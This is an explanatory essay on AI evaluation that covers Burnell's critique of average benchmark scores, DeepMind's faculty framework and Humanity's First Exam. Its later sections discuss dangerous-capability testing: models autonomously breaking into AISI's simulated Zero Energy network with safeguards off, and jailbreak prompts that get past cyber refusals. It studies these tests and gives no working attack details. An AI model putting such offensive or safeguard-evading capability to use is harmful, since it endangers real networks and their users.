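Other researchers have found a more dominant common factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports two factors from an analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. One was strongly related to every benchmark, and the other combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

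Single indices that combine results from many benchmarks remain popular. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes one too. These indices make it easy to follow progress over time, especially when new models are better than old ones at almost everything, but they are less informative about a particular use. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, OpenAI's model of that name came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index and third on an index of coding agents, but last among the models compared with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

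The HELM correlations give an estimate of how much information a single score loses. If every pair of the 27 tasks had a correlation of 0.56, the average of all 27 would have a correlation of about 0.76 with a typical single task, leaving about 42% of the variance between models on that task unexplained. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but not for choosing a model for one important job. Even a common factor that perfectly explained the differences between models would not show which instances a given model fails. In the Animal-AI data, the average score ranked the agents well, but the features of each instance still improved predictions of individual results.

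Burden and colleagues object to relying on such factors at all, because they depend on which systems are in the sample. Adding newly released models can change the estimated abilities of older, unchanged ones. Models in the HELM sample ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Comparing very small models with very large ones makes abilities look more closely linked, since the large models are better at most things. Individual strengths and weaknesses would stand out more among models of similar size.

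This objection weakens the case for one dominant factor, but it applies equally to Burnell's three factors. In *Not a Number*, he and his co-authors had recommended deriving features from theory rather than from patterns in a population of systems. The factor analysis departed from that advice, and his next large project followed it again.

### Ten faculties and a human baseline

Thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind, with Burnell as first author, developed the framework that Burnell and Kelly announced in March 2026. Its purpose is to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Drawing on psychology and neuroscience, the researchers divide these abilities into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring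 one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Testers would first give a system tasks of varying difficulty and format for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school and were otherwise representative of the population. People and systems would get the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers would calculate what percentage of the people the system outperformed. The ten percentages would make up the system's cognitive profile.

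Comparing a system with people avoids part of the problem with factor analysis, because the system's percentile does not change when a competitor releases a better model. A profile also shows where a system is weak. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, likewise divides cognition into ten abilities, but it weights each at 10% and adds them into one AGI score. A system with almost no long-term memory could still get a high total, while Burnell's profile would place it near the bottom for memory.

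However, the framework still reduces the results within each faculty to one score. The researchers suggest either combining the task results or using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a system's ability and each question's difficulty together. A system that plans very well but cannot resist impulses could get an ordinary score for executive functions, which is the problem Burnell and his co-authors complained about in *Science*. Publishing the results for each task would fix this, but it would make the profile longer and harder to read.

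Percentiles also don't directly predict success. A system could outperform 99% of people on a very hard test and still get most questions wrong. It could also be right 95% of the time but rank near the bottom if the test is very easy. A grid of reward size and distance gives a success rate for each kind of instance, which is closer to what a user needs to know.

The researchers illustrate the framework with three hypothetical systems: one with serious weaknesses, one that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, and one that outperforms everyone in the sample on every faculty. They expect the second kind of system to do well in many real situations. Testing this hypothesis would require measuring systems' profiles and recording how the same systems perform in use.

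### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a narrower benchmark that tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. Burnell is the seventh of its nine authors. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and many include a picture. In one question, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

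Each family has an original question and three variations that change details such as the wording or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model must answer each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 times out of 16. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% of families. This figure is probably an estimate rather than a simple count, since 92.4% of 136 families is not a whole number and the researchers sampled six answers to each question, not four.

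On single attempts, Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated in a small number of families. In this respect Astra is more like Juohmaru than Sparklemotion, and knowing which families it fails would make it much more predictable. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects.

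The stricter measure also separated models that looked almost equal. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their scores for whole families ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The order at the very top stayed the same, with GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon second and third on both measures, according to Faisal and to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. As with the Animal-AI agents, the average was useful for identifying the best system but not for predicting how often it would fail.

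The benchmark can't support Rojas's conclusion that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. That figure is a share of question families, and the questions are not a fair sample of easy ones. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Models will probably fail less often on easy questions not selected this way.

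The results also lack the human comparison that Burnell's framework calls for. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, and the researchers used their answers to confirm that the questions were easy. A single attempt does not show how many people would get all 16 answers in a family right, so it is unclear whether 92.4% is better or worse than human reliability.

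## Judging dangerous capabilities and publishing the evidence

Burnell worries about average scores largely because of how people act on them. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that "we could become overconfident in the capabilities of our systems" and deploy them where they aren't safe or reliable. He gave GPT-4's bar-exam rank as an example of a result that could mislead people this way. He thought academic practice was improving, since conferences and journals had begun to recommend or require sharing code and data. He worried more about companies such as OpenAI, because they were turning from research to product development and might publish only flattering results.

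A decision about safety may depend on how often a system fails where failure would cause serious harm, or on whether the system can do something dangerous at all, such as break into a company's network. An average score is a poor guide to either.

### How often a system fails where failure is costly

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to estimate something like this:

expected harm = (how often situation 1 comes up × failure rate in it × cost of a failure there) + (the same for situation 2) + …

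An average score weights each situation by how often it appears in the test rather than in real use, and it counts every failure equally. A legal model loses the same one mark for misremembering an obscure case as for getting a filing deadline wrong.

The two self-driving cars in *Not a Number* show why the pattern of failures matters. Suppose each car makes 1,000 test journeys, 50 of them on winding roads in heavy fog. Car A crashes on 20 of those 50 and on no others. Car B also crashes 20 times, but evenly across all conditions. Both complete 98% of their journeys safely. If the operator keeps both cars off winding roads in heavy fog, Car A has no crashes in the other 950 journeys, while Car B still has about 19.

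Burnell and colleagues give the example of a 62.5% safe-journey rate and write that such a number is neither informative about current performance nor predictive of new instances. That is a little too strong. If the next journey comes from the same mix of roads and weather, and the operator knows nothing else about it, 62.5% is the right forecast. It stops being right when the mix changes or the operator can see the conditions for that journey.

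Breaking results down by condition also has a weakness here, because dangerous conditions are often rare. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Car A's 950 journeys without a crash put its failure rate in those conditions below about 0.3%. After 50 journeys in snow without a crash, the failure rate could still be almost 6%, which is far too high for a car. Testers therefore need to include many more journeys in rare conditions than a random sample would contain.

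### Whether a system can do a dangerous thing at all

A model with a low average score on a dangerous task can still be a risk, because someone who fails can often try again. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would look weak on a leaderboard, but it would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

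Some testers therefore count tasks that a model solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the OpenAI model's cyber abilities, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once. Humanity's First Exam instead requires a model to be right every time to pass a family of questions. A model that solved every task on exactly one attempt in ten would score 100% by Irregular's rule and 0% by the exam's.

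In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a clearer case. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's network. It was AISI's hardest test network so far, with stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave three OpenAI models an objective to pursue without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault.

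Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. That uncertainty hardly matters, because a single success would have shown that the model could complete the task. The test conditions matter much more. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the caveats in AISI's technical report.

| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | The success rate does not describe the models as the public uses them |
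| No security team watched or responded | The test could not show whether the models would escape notice |
| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | The result applies to an attacker who already has a foothold |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | The models had fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No person steered the models | A skilled operator might have got better results |

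The lack of defenders matters especially because the median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A security team would have had that long to notice an intruder. If the team had responded to a failed attempt, the next attempt would no longer have been independent of it, and the formula for repeated attempts would overstate the danger.

Burnell would call starting access an instance feature. In the next version of the network, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold in it. This is the kind of systematic variation Burnell recommends. The published rate so far covers only one starting point and one network, so in Burnell's terms, GPT-6.2 Astra attempted a single instance 12 times. The repetition makes luck an unlikely explanation for the result, but it does not show how success varies between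 companies' networks.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for what the models can do, since more computing power or better tools might take them further. But the results are not a floor for the models' success rate against real companies, which could be well below 100% once defenders respond.

The comparison between the models is more reliable, because all three were tested on the same network. But AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. A run of failures is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since even 12 failures in 12 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of 22%.

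A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed both of the cyber ranges it was then using. *Not a Number* gives a simpler example. An agent that can't navigate will fail a test of whether it knows that hidden objects still exist if the test requires it to cross the arena. Burnell and his co-authors recommend testing for this knowledge only within the known limits of the agent's ability to navigate.

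Press coverage of Zero Energy also shows a risk in reporting individual results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) uses the time of the fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes, in its headline. The median was almost three times as long and would have given readers a better idea of how long an attack usually took. A summary figure can therefore protect against the selective reporting that Burnell worries about.

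### Why ability is not the same as safety

In the framework that Burnell and Kelly announced in 2026, Burnell and his DeepMind co-authors distinguish what an AI system can do from what it tends to do. Ability tests do not establish a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values, and the framework does not provide the other tests needed to measure them.

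Zero Energy illustrates the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. The Astra models broke into the network because AISI told them to, so the result doesn't show that they would attack a company unprompted. A model that failed the test might still be reckless with the abilities it had. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. If so, the newer model had more dangerous capabilities but safer tendencies. A single safety score would have to combine the two, and the right weights depend on who controls the model.

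The DeepMind researchers also write that cognitive tests are "not a substitute" for testing a system on the work it will do once deployed, which they consider "absolutely critical". This brings Burnell closer to Raji's call for tests that fit real use, though he still wants ability tests, partly to explain why a system failed.

They recommend testing a whole system, with its built-in tools, because results for the model alone may not represent how the system behaves in use. AISI instead tested the models without safeguards. Both kinds of test are useful because testers learn what an ordinary user could get the system to do with the safeguards on, and what could happen if someone got round them. The second kind also shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

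### Open results and private tests

Burnell's advice on publication has changed. In 2023, he and his colleagues asked researchers to release every recorded result and information about every test instance. In the 2026 framework, he and his DeepMind colleagues say that ideally tests would be private and an independent third party would audit the tasks and results. They argue that many good benchmarks are fully public and so open to contamination.

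The *Science* paper allowed exceptions for privacy and "practical constraints", and a developer could cite contamination as a practical constraint. But contamination threatens every benchmark worth keeping, so such a broad exception would leave the rule with little effect.

A better compromise would be for testers to keep the questions private but publish a row for each instance, with its features and the system's score. For a driving test, a row might read "heavy fog, winding road, night: failed". Outsiders could then break down the results by any recorded feature, without seeing anything that would help a developer train for the test.

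Outsiders with only a table of labels and scores could not look for features that the testers had missed. For example, nobody had labelled the copyright tags in the horse pictures, so the table would not have revealed them. An auditor with access to the pictures might have found the tags, but only by thinking to look. Burnell told VentureBeat in 2023 that outsiders could use evaluation data in ways the original researchers "might not think of", and one auditor is a poor replacement for all of those outsiders. Audited access is a good way to check that a score was reported honestly, but a much less effective way to discover what the score means.

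*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests that testers could narrow the gap by holding back part of a benchmark, giving verified researchers access, or publishing everything after a fixed delay. The paper also argues that openness can help against contamination, because developers need to know the test questions to remove them from their training data. This only works if developers want to remove them, although published answers might help outsiders catch those who don't.

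A delay seems the most promising of these. Once testers have replaced a set of questions, a leak of the old set does little harm, and outsiders can examine it in full. But testers then need a steady supply of new questions, which must be as hard as the old ones for scores to be comparable over time.

Dangerous material is harder to handle than retired exam questions, which are harmless, because a working method of attack may stay useful for years. The 2023 guidelines recommend providing a full or partial trace of what a system did if testers recorded one, but in a test of dangerous abilities, the trace of a success may be the most harmful part of the record. Some of Irregular's challenges involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and publishing the details before the makers fix them would put users at risk. The *Science* paper does not discuss this hazard.

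Testers can still publish the starting conditions, the number of attempts, and the outcome, time and cost of each attempt, because these reveal little about how to carry out an attack. Readers could then see that the five-hour run was unusual, or that a model had succeeded only from a privileged starting point. Testers could give the traces to auditors and to the people who defend real systems.

### What evaluators and companies publish

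Full release has proved practical for ordinary benchmarks. HELM's early release, for example, made Burnell's factor analysis of language models possible. OpenEval, the archive introduced in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, puts results from HELM and other sources into one format. It contains 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 instances, according to the full paper (the abstract on Microsoft's website gives slightly lower figures). On average, each model has answered at most about 15% of the instances, and some datasets cover only 11 models, so comparisons across the whole archive will have large gaps.

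The researchers used it to check the quality of individual questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, they found some questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Such a question may be ambiguously worded or have a wrong answer key, and the benchmark's average score doesn't show this.

They also examined simple deduction puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. When they grouped the puzzles by which models solved them and which failed, the groups matched the correct answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore seem to have depended partly on which animal each model tended to name, and not only on deduction.

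This supports Burnell's case better than his own horse example, because the researchers found the problem from the records, without tracing a model's calculations or editing the questions. But they needed the correct answer to each puzzle. If the test's owners had published only scores, outsiders could have seen that the puzzles formed three groups, but not why.

Reports on dangerous capabilities increasingly include more than an average score, though often less than Burnell asked for in 2023. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals. AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon", based on how long human experts would need for the tasks that a model can complete. AISI warns that time horizons are an inexact predictor of performance, because models fail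 some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

Irregular breaks down its results on one set of challenges by difficulty:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

The breakdown shows that the newer model improved most on the easy challenges and still could not solve the hardest. Burnell's method relies on features that make success less likely as difficulty rises, but GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. There may be too few challenges at each level for the differences to be meaningful, or the levels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for these models. The results for each challenge would help readers judge which explanation is right.

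OpenAI's main figure for one of its safeguards is an average. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the average doesn't show which kinds of jailbreak made up the 8.5% that still got through. If those successes were scattered at random, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. If they came from a few types of prompt that nearly always worked, anyone who knew one of those types could get through almost every time, but OpenAI would know exactly what to fix. Refusal rates for each type of jailbreak would distinguish the two cases, and OpenAI could publish them without printing any of the prompts. Someone who got past the model's refusal could still be stopped by other safeguards,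 since OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk.
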